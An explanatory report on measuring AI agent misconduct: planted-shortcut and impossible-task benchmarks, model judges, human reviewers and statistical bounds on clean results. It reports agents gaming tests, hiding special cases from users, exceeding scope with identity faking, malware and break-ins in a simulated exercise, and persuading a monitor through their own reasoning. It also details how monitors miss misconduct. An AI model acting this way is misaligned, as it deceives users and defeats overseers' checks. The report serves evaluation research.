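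Testing a model trained to cheat shows whether the benchmark can detect cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The benchmark can therefore detect a tendency to cheat, at least in a model that learned it on similar coding tasks.

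### What a pass proves

A pass is strong evidence that the code violates the description, provided the changed tests contradict it. Zhong and colleagues checked this for SWE-bench by running the original correct solution and an empty one. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of these solutions passed. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

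Even when tests really do contradict the task, passing them doesn't prove that an agent intended to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the few agents that still passed mostly seemed to have written code general enough to accommodate unexpected tests. Phan and colleagues also object that contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair the task openly. In Ghosh's study, agents asked for a final report named their special case in all 55 cheating runs. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cheating runs. A user who received the code without a report would have no warning, but failing to mention a special case is different from lying about it.

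One response is to make an impossible task look possible. In a CheatBench task, the agent has to count roughly 1,000 jigsaw pieces by eye and may check its answer three times. The checker rejects the correct count and accepts only an eight-digit number planted in a file. An agent is very unlikely to guess that number, so an accepted answer is nearly conclusive evidence that it used forbidden information. The agent sees only that its counts are rejected, which is plausible for such a tedious task.

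Evaluators can also use tasks that can be solved honestly but include a shortcut. *Breaking Bad* (2026) uses coding tasks in which a model can solve the problem, fail honestly or call a planted shortcut named zzz. These tasks are closer to ordinary work, but success alone doesn't show whether the model used the shortcut, so the grader has to check the solution for it.

### A simulated exercise with no permitted solution

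After the break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor simulates the internet around the agent, including the people it meets there. Getting the flag would prove that the agent had exceeded its scope, but Anthropic counted every run with at least one severely harmful act, even if the agent never got the flag. Such acts include faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into another party's system.

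Out of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 committed such an act in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Five other Claude models had rates between 12% and 39%. The task brought out behavior that Anthropic's earlier audits had missed, and the company now includes it in its standard pre-release tests.

Anthropic expects these rates to be higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to elicit misbehavior and can adapt to what the agent does. It also warns against using the rates to rank the models precisely, since they depend on how the auditor works.

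A deeper problem is that models were right when they judged the setting to be simulated. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

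This could be an excuse, as Anthropic suspects of Mythos 5, or a sound inference from messages that read like a language model's writing. It's impossible to tell which from the simulation. A model that attacks only fictional companies might be safe in real use, but Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated while it attacked a real company.

Anthropic built a related scenario from parts of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried out the attack. This result is more informative than most clean results because Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat. That version attacked in 38% of runs, which shows that the attack is possible in the scenario and that the grader can detect it. The production models might still attack in a less simplified setting.

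### What these designs cost

Each design detects one kind of misconduct, chosen in advance. CheatBench's results show that one kind may reveal little about another. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run of the menial computation tasks and in none of the drawing or software engineering tasks. An evaluator who had planted shortcuts only in software tasks would have seen no cheating. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

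The tasks may also look artificial. Phan and colleagues reran another team's chess test, in which an agent could secretly consult a chess program. The original prompt was to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When they changed that sentence to be about the agent's ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, with 20 runs per version. They attribute the high original rates to the agents' confusion about what they were expected to do with an impossible task. The new wording is also less demanding, so it may have made cheating less tempting.

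Searching the run records for signs of suspicion helps only a little. Only one of Ghosh's 570 baseline records contained a remark that the task looked like a test, but those records omitted the models' private reasoning. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 75% of the runs in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62% of the others. Suspicion could still discourage cheating, because an agent usually has to find the bait before it can suspect it or take it, and this could explain the higher rate.

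Live exercises should avoid impossible tasks, even though such tasks make Anthropic's simulated exercise revealing. Agents that can't complete a task often look for a solution beyond its limits, which is dangerous outside a simulation. For this reason, Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every cybersecurity challenge is solvable.

Finally, these rates apply only to the situation the designers created. To estimate how often an agent does harm in use, evaluators also need to know how often that situation arises:

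harmful runs = all runs × share with the situation × rate of harm in that situation

Suppose an agent does harm in 31% of tasks that have no permitted solution. A million real tasks will produce about 310 harmful runs if one in 1,000 has no permitted solution, but only about three if one in 100,000 does. Anthropic doesn't know how often such tasks occur in real use, so its 31% figure for Opus 5 is compatible with either total.

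## Model judges and human readers

Planted files, network alerts and impossible tasks each detect a kind of misconduct that somebody chose in advance. A capable model or person reading the run record might not have this limit, because evaluators could ask whether anything in it is concerning without writing a criterion for each kind of harm. *Telling FIBS* (2026) comes close to this by prompting several AI monitors to judge whether an agent has done anything the user "did not ask for or would not want", with a few examples.

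If this worked reliably, it would solve much of the oracle problem, because the reader could also recognize misbehavior that nobody had thought of. But it depends on four assumptions:

- The reader sees evidence of the misbehavior.
- The reader knows that the conduct was wrong.
- The reader checks each step.
- The reader's errors are independent of the agent's. Otherwise the reader will tend to approve whatever the agent got wrong.

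### Testing a judge on paired runs

Mohammadi's study of the simulated refund desk tests whether a judge sees the evidence and checks each step. Its 400 runs consist of 100 correct ones and 50 with each of six planted faults.

Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen 2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a workstation. One read only the request and the agent's final reply. The other read every step and had instructions to check each one against the refund procedure.

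Besides each judge's sensitivity, Mohammadi calculated its paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with its clean parent, the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their clean parents

The table gives both measures, with paired discrimination in percentage points.

| Planted fault | Reply-only judge: sensitivity | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: sensitivity | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination |
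|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Stops before finishing | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |

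The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs and the step-checking judge flagged none.

### Why sensitivity alone misleads

The first four faults in the table leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean parent and gave both the same verdict. Its sensitivity to these faults is therefore only the rate at which it flagged correct runs of the same kind. For example, it flagged 74% of refunds made without an eligibility check, but it also flagged 74% of their clean parents.

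The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated a case because the item was non-refundable, the return window had closed or the order belonged to someone else. Mohammadi could plant a skipped eligibility check only where a refund was due, so this fault appeared in runs that the judge often flagged even when the agent had made no mistake.

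Subtracting the overall false alarm rate would still leave 74 − 33 = 41 points of apparent detection for the skipped check, although the judge had detected nothing. Pairing removes this error because it compares runs that differ only in the fault.

Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge's sensitivity to the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, even though the judge read the same text as before, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

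Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, is the most extreme example of the problem. It read every step and caught 99% of the faults, more than any other judge, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs.

### What the judge reads and what it checks

A judge that reads only the final product may miss cheating in other kinds of work too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one task, two AI judges agreed on 41 cases of cheating, all based on evidence from the run record rather than anything directly visible in the code.

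Mohammadi also tested how much the instructions matter. When the 14B model read every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four faults was 69 points instead of 100. It still caught every refund made without an eligibility check and every refund for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

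The judge missed invented claims in replies even when it was instructed to check every step and given the rule that a reply may assert only what the tools' results support. One faulty reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had also canceled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In 11 of its 41 misses of this kind, the judge mentioned the invented claim and accepted it.

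The judge's few successes also nearly all involved the same invented promise. The promises came from a list of four sentences. The judge caught the one about a 10-euro voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

A model judge may also miss an error because it doesn't check the work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed financial figures that another AI had drafted. The reviewer almost always checked either all of the figures or none, depending on the costs given in the prompt. In one experiment, it corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the errors it missed there seem to have come from not checking.

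Mohammadi's detection rate of zero for faults that leave the reply unchanged applies to any judge that reads only the request and the reply, however capable it is. The other numbers come from one simulated desk, two small models and faults that each change a single step. Current frontier models may well notice more of the invented promises.

The step-checking judge did worse on live runs. Mohammadi had the 14B model act as the agent in 60 runs, and the rule checker and an outcome check flagged 13 of them, all for stopping too early. The judge caught only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the planted ones ended with a promise to get back to the customer.

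### Knowing that the conduct was wrong

A model judge can read the step where an agent misbehaves and still consider it harmless. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. For some tasks, the project's stored history accidentally included the official fix, and an agent used the command `git log` to find it. The researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step." After they described the exploit, the same model recognized the problem immediately.

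This example involved only one action and one judge, and a newer model might recognize the trick without help. But the first answer was understandable, because programmers read a project's history all the time. Doing so is cheating here only because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can find the fix itself.

A judge can't infer some norms from general knowledge. Anthropic took a classifier that normally blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent and ran it on the records of three of its cybersecurity incidents. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. The classifier is instructed to allow intended exercise activity, but a judge can't identify that activity without the list of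 permitted machines.

Training a judge on many examples of misbehavior may not enable it to detect new kinds. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 examples of misbehavior, each paired with an acceptable response to the same request. The examples include insecure code, answers biased by a misleading hint, and attempts to game an evaluation. Models that missed less misbehavior generally raised more false alarms. The researchers then trained a small open model on 153,581 further examples. It improved mainly on misbehavior similar to its training examples, and the improvement didn't reliably extend to new kinds.

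### Errors that judges share

Software testers have long used a second program as an oracle. A pseudo-oracle, which Davis and Weyuker described in 1981, is a separately written program meant to do the same job as the program under test. The tester runs both on the same inputs, and if the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. But if both make the same mistake, the outputs agree and the test passes.

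In an experiment Knight and Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Language models may have even more in common than separate programmers do, because developers train them on much of the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions to nine models from seven families. Each question asked whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the models were worth. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the formula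 is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

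People often disagree about questions like these, and none of the questions involved an agent's run. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when models chose the better of two responses. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes on one dataset and 2.9 on a dataset about safety.

More capable models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Using a judge from a different developer than the agent's is therefore sensible, but it does not guarantee that the judge's errors are independent of the agent's.

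Asking the same judge several times helps even less. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples from the step-checking judge, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and for 32 of those, none of the three samples flagged the run.

Evaluators who use several judges can catch more misbehavior by investigating every run that any judge flags. In Mohammadi's data, this rule raised the share of invented promises caught from 16% to 36%, and the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how many correct answers a majority vote can discard. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but someone would still have to work out which one.

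### When the agent's reasoning persuades the monitor

A judge can also repeat the agent's own error. The Anthropic monitor that would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident reads run records afterwards, including the agent's written reasoning, and looks mainly for sabotage and unusually reckless acts. When Anthropic tested it on the record of that incident, it accepted the agent's claim that its surroundings were simulated and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When it was given the record without the agent's reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

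Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have made it miss a different incident. In the research model's case, the monitor reacted only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning. The tool calls and results didn't trigger it, possibly because they gave little sign that anyone had been harmed. Evaluators could run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any run that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

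An agent's reasoning can persuade people too, as it did in Anthropic's July account of the incidents. Even after a longer investigation, the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about how much weight to give a model's description of its own reasoning.

### How well people read run records

Barr and colleagues describe people as the final source of oracle information when no automated method is adequate. People also often supply the labels researchers use to test AI judges, although people miss errors too.

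*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants who reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants who reviewed these runs noticed, and none of the three found the correct answer.

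In the second study, participants saw an agent's finished answer with one of three summaries and decided whether the answer was correct. They could also open the full record. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

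The third study tested an interface based on the checklist. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small and examined wrong answers rather than misconduct, and the tasks differed between the three summaries. Still, they give little reason to assume that a person who reads a record will notice what is wrong with it.

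Reviews in the second study took between six and a half and nine minutes on average, including the time participants spent explaining their decisions. Even at the faster pace, one person would need more than seven years of full-time work to review the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July, and many of those runs were probably far longer. The study's sessions lasted only an hour, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes when a reader gets tired after a full day of reviewing. Some participants in the first study had doubts about the agent's process but chose not to investigate.

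Readers also disagree, and how much depends on the question. In *SecondChance* (2026), two readers answered six specific questions about each of ten customer-service runs, such as whether the customer had explicitly agreed to a change. They gave the same answer all 60 times, though both had co-written the paper. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of readers judged whether an agent had respected its safety limits throughout a run, and agreed on 128 of 160 runs. For AgentBoundary, the benchmark that varies an agent's permissions, Yang and colleagues report 98.6% agreement on whether an agent had misused a tool, but only 49.6% on its helpfulness, rated on a four-point scale. If misuse was rare, the 98.6% may partly reflect chance agreement.

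Finding the source of a failure in a long record is especially difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) asked computer science graduate students to find the step that caused an agent to fail. Two readers of the same run chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Even so, people can be better than models at diagnosing failures. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students each identified how an agent had gone wrong in 60% to 72% of 50 unsafe runs, while the best model scored 16.5% on the benchmark.

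### People who see the judge's verdict first

Evaluators can save time by having a model mark suspicious passages for a person to check. But the person may then simply confirm the model's findings. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer could see the automatic labels for 90 agent runs, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels at once instead of answering each question separately. The paper acknowledges that this favors agreement.

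*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) found signs of the same problem with AI-generated video ads. Reviewers accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings that a product looked wrong. When reviewers worked without seeing the findings, their labels supported only 46%. Reviewers who saw the findings may have deferred to the judge, or they may have noticed real defects they would otherwise have missed.

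AI assistance can also make people more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court files met a list of legal requirements. Those with an AI assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The assistant provided citations, which may have made its suggestions easier to check. Evaluators can test whether a model's verdicts help their own reviewers by having some reviewers read a sample of runs without the verdicts, including runs the model passed.

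### Combining open-ended reading with rules

Open-ended reading is most valuable for discovering misbehavior that no rule covers yet. Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to help people do this without reading every record. The tool summarizes each action an agent took and places similar actions close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group of runs, such as one model's runs, has more actions than the others. A person looks at examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

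The researchers used this tool to find a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of actions in which it searched the project's history and copied the original code. No one had set the tool to look for this, and the review took less than ten minutes. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

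Hodoscope works best when misbehavior is more common in one group than in another. If every model in the comparison copied the code equally often, the difference would disappear. A single bad run may also be too rare to form a visible cluster. Even the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents might have been too few to form one among so many others.

Once a person has found a new kind of misbehavior, evaluators can add a criterion for it. For Commit0, a simple rule could flag commands that retrieve code from the project's history. Evaluators could apply this rule to every run with almost no effort, and an agent's explanation couldn't change the result.

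Evaluators can also add the discovery to a judge's instructions, but they should test the effect. Zhong and colleagues gave six examples of cheating they had found with Hodoscope to several judges. At a false alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1 caught 44% of the cheating runs, up from 36%. GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have drawn its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

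Broad and narrow judges can also be combined. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses one judge for overeager behavior in general and three that each look for a specific behavior. A person checked 30 of the narrow judges' verdicts, judging each case before seeing the verdict. One rubric counted any file edit the agent made while answering a question, but the person ignored edits that seemed unimportant. The paper correctly treats this as a misreading of the rubric, but the disagreement could also prompt the developers to ask whether the rubric should count such edits.

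Mohammadi's results show how rules and a judge can each catch faults the other misses. His eight rules caught 200 of the 300 planted faults, and the step-checking judge caught 257. Together they would have caught 259, so the rules would have added only two faults to the judge's total. In the live runs, though, they would have added seven of the 13 early stops. The 41 planted faults that both missed were all invented promises. Catching those would take a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tools' results. Mohammadi didn't test one, but evaluators could use the same pairs to measure how often it flags a reply with an invented promise and how often it flags the original.

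## What a clean result supports

Suppose developers run a refund agent 3,000 times and the grader flags nothing. The agent may still misbehave, either so rarely that it didn't happen in these runs or in a way the grader misses. The number of runs and the grader's sensitivity determine how high the true rate of misbehavior could be.

### The bound from zero flags

Let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent misbehaves, *s* the grader's sensitivity and *n* the number of independent runs. The chance that a run contains misbehavior and gets flagged for it is *p* × *s*, so the chance that this never happens in *n* runs is:

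(1 − p × s)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately:

p < 3 ÷ (n × s)

For 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate is 0.1% if the grader catches all misbehavior and 0.2% if it catches half. If the grader catches none (*s* = 0), there is no bound, because an agent that misbehaved in every run would produce no flags. False alarms don't loosen the bound, since they only make zero flags less likely.

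Medical researchers use the same formula, without *s*, for drugs that caused no side effects in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Veterinarians include *s* when they test animals to show that a region is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that veterinarians must first define what counts as a case and choose the infection rate they want to rule out.

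Ruling out rare misbehavior takes many runs. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in one of every 23,501 runs with possible internet access. At that rate, evaluators with a perfect grader would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one break-in.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt benchmark with no harmful outputs. That assumes the grader catches every harmful output. If it caught half, the chance would be 77%. But Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result can be nearly useless for rarer harms, since it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

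### Why one sensitivity figure is not enough

A grader's sensitivity differs between kinds of misbehavior, because each kind leaves different evidence and needs a criterion that covers it. The overall figure is an average, weighted by each kind's share *w* of all misbehavior:

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

The eight rules in Mohammadi's study caught every planted fault of four kinds and none of the other two, for an average sensitivity of 0.67. Using that average, the bound for 3,000 clean runs would be 0.15%, but there is no bound for invented promises, which no rule covers. The average also depends on Mohammadi's choice to plant equal numbers of each kind. If the two missed kinds made up 90% of a live agent's misbehavior, sensitivity would be 0.1 and the overall bound would be 1%.

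A test that flags no defects can be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations. If the gate caught every defective conversation, that result would put the rate of defective conversations below about 3%. But human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded assertion.

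A model judge also scored the conversations, but the gate did not use its scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, and the gate failed none of them. The judge had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalization. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice."

### Estimating sensitivity from planted faults

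Planted faults give an estimate of the grader's sensitivity, *s*, for one kind of misbehavior at a time. If the grader flags 20 of 20, the result supports only a sensitivity above about 0.86 at 95% confidence, because a grader with a sensitivity of 0.86 would also catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Catching 50 of 50 raises this lower bound to 0.94, and 100 of 100 raises it to 0.97.

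The uncertainty about *s* adds to the uncertainty about *p*. Developers who want 95% confidence in the final bound can use 97.5% confidence for each step. Catching 20 of 20 then supports only a sensitivity above 0.83, and the 3 in the formula becomes 3.7. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

Repeating a test on the same fault may add little information. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. If these were 72 independent tests, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 88% to 99%. But the three audits of each model always agreed, so they provide only as much information as 24 tests, and the interval is 80% to 99%.

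Testing a judge on runs with only one planted defect each can also make it look better than it is. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), two models audited runs with two planted defects each. Depending on the setting, they reported exactly one defect in 62% to 100% of tasks, and both in no more than 33%. A judge that reports a formatting error and stops there could miss a skipped eligibility check in the same run.

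Real faults may be harder to catch than planted ones, too. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 96% of planted early stops in the main experiment, which would put the bound for 3,000 clean runs at 0.10%. In live runs it caught 6 of 13, which would raise the bound to 0.22%. With only 13 cases, the judge's true sensitivity to live early stops could be as low as 22%, which would raise the bound to about 0.45%.

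### Correcting for misses and false alarms

When a grader does flag some runs, the share it flags usually isn't the share with misbehavior. If *f* is the false alarm rate, then:

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for *p* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a grader flags 5% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 3%. The corrected rate of bad runs is 0.02 ÷ 0.57, or about 3.5%. Of 10,000 runs, about 351 are bad, and the grader flags about 211 of them. Its other 289 flags are false alarms.

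Researchers have recently applied this correction to model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In one of its examples, evaluators need about 200 human-labeled responses to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of that width may be good enough for comparing accuracy scores, but not for measuring a misbehavior rate of 3.5%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction shrank a difference between two conditions from 11 percentage points to 3. With only 48 labeled examples per condition, the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

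When misbehavior is rare, the false alarm rate matters most. If it were 4% instead of 3% in the example above, the corrected rate would fall by half, to 1.8%. Even with 1,100 labeled good runs, a measured false alarm rate of 3% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. The formula gives a negative rate when the share of runs flagged is below the false alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero.

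Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by having people check every flag and discard the false alarms. The corrected rate is then the confirmed share divided by *s*. In the example, 2.1% ÷ 0.6 again gives 3.5%. Meletis and colleagues note that veterinarians usually assume there are no false alarms because they investigate every positive test.

Error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a judge on two models' answers to biology questions. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, which was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 makes the result very unstable. Using one model's error rates for both could make the worse model appear better.

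The correction doesn't help with a clean result. Zhang and colleagues point out that it turns zero flags into an estimate of zero or less, even if the grader misses nearly everything.

### Estimating what two graders both missed

Evaluators with two graders can also estimate the number of misses without planting faults. They can use capture–recapture, a method first used to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to 1896, when Petersen devised it to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord.

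Suppose grader A finds 40 bad runs and grader B finds 30, people confirm all of them, and 20 are on both lists. B caught 20 of A's 40, so B seems to catch half of all bad runs. If B's 30 are half of the total, there are 60:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the graders found 50 different bad runs (40 + 30 − 20), so both missed about 10.

This assumes that B is just as likely to catch a run A missed as one A caught. The assumption fails when the graders share blind spots. Suppose there are another 40 bad runs with misbehavior that neither grader has a criterion for. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 60, but there are actually 100 bad runs, and both graders missed the same 50.

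The estimate is also too low if both graders merely find the same runs difficult. Suppose there are 50 obvious cases that each grader catches 80% of the time, and 50 subtle ones that each catches 10% of the time. Each grader finds about 45 cases, and about 32.5 of those are found by both, so the estimate is about 62 instead of 100. If the graders specialize in different kinds of misbehavior, the estimate can be too high, because few of their finds overlap.

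In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently labeled 80 conversations. One flagged 15, the other flagged 9, and 8 were the same. If all the flags were correct, this overlap would suggest about 17 defective conversations in total, only one more than the 16 they found between them. But they read the same transcripts with the same instructions, so they could easily have missed the same defects.

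More graders help only if they don't all miss the same things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which research papers to include in a review, some made by people and some by language models. Seven of the 316 relevant papers appeared in only one set, and in each case it was a set made by people. The study couldn't count relevant papers that every screener missed.

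If neither grader finds anything, the capture–recapture formula divides zero by zero, so evaluators can't use it to interpret a clean result directly. They can use it on earlier runs with known misbehavior to estimate each grader's sensitivity.

### When runs are not independent

Three thousand runs are rarely 3,000 separate tests. They might consist of 100 scenarios with 30 runs each, and an agent that behaves well in one run of a scenario will probably behave well in the next. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the same problem with animals from one herd, and adjusts for it with the design effect:

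design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent runs. If *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 6.8 and the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 441 independent runs. With a perfect grader, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. If *ρ* is 1, the effective number of runs is 100, one per scenario, and the bound is about 3%. Kaur cautions that this adjustment is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for the final figure.

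A clean result gives no information about *ρ* because all the verdicts are the same, so a cautious reader can count scenarios instead of runs. In Anthropic's incidents, four of the six runs it found in July involved the same scenario, which suggests that this caution is reasonable.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two benchmarks of harmful requests resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled real users' queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers write.

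### What a report needs to state

Published safety reports often omit the figures needed for these calculations. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harm with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. That measure, from the Claude 2 model card, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't calculate what share of the responses were harmful.

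To interpret a zero, a reader needs the following for each kind of misbehavior:

- what counted as misbehavior, which criterion covered it and what the grader could read
- how many runs reached a situation where it could occur, and how many different scenarios they came from
- how many planted faults the grader caught, out of how many, and how closely they resembled real ones
- how many runs the grader flagged before anyone discarded false alarms
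- how the evaluators chose the tasks, and how these differ from real use

The table shows what such a report might contain for 3,000 runs of the refund agent, each with a different scenario and none with a confirmed flag. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on how often the agent misbehaves in the relevant situation, accounting for uncertainty about sensitivity. This bound assumes that the planted faults are as hard to catch as real ones.

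| Kind of misbehavior | Runs that reached the situation | Planted faults caught | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without an eligibility check | 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 0.22% |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 600 | 20 of 20 | 0.74% |
| Invented promise in the reply | 3,000 | 0 of 20 | None |
| Disclosure of another customer's address | 0 | 20 of 20 | None |

A report that gave only the total would show zero violations in 3,000 runs. The table shows that the developers still need both a criterion for invented promises and scenarios in which the agent could disclose an address.
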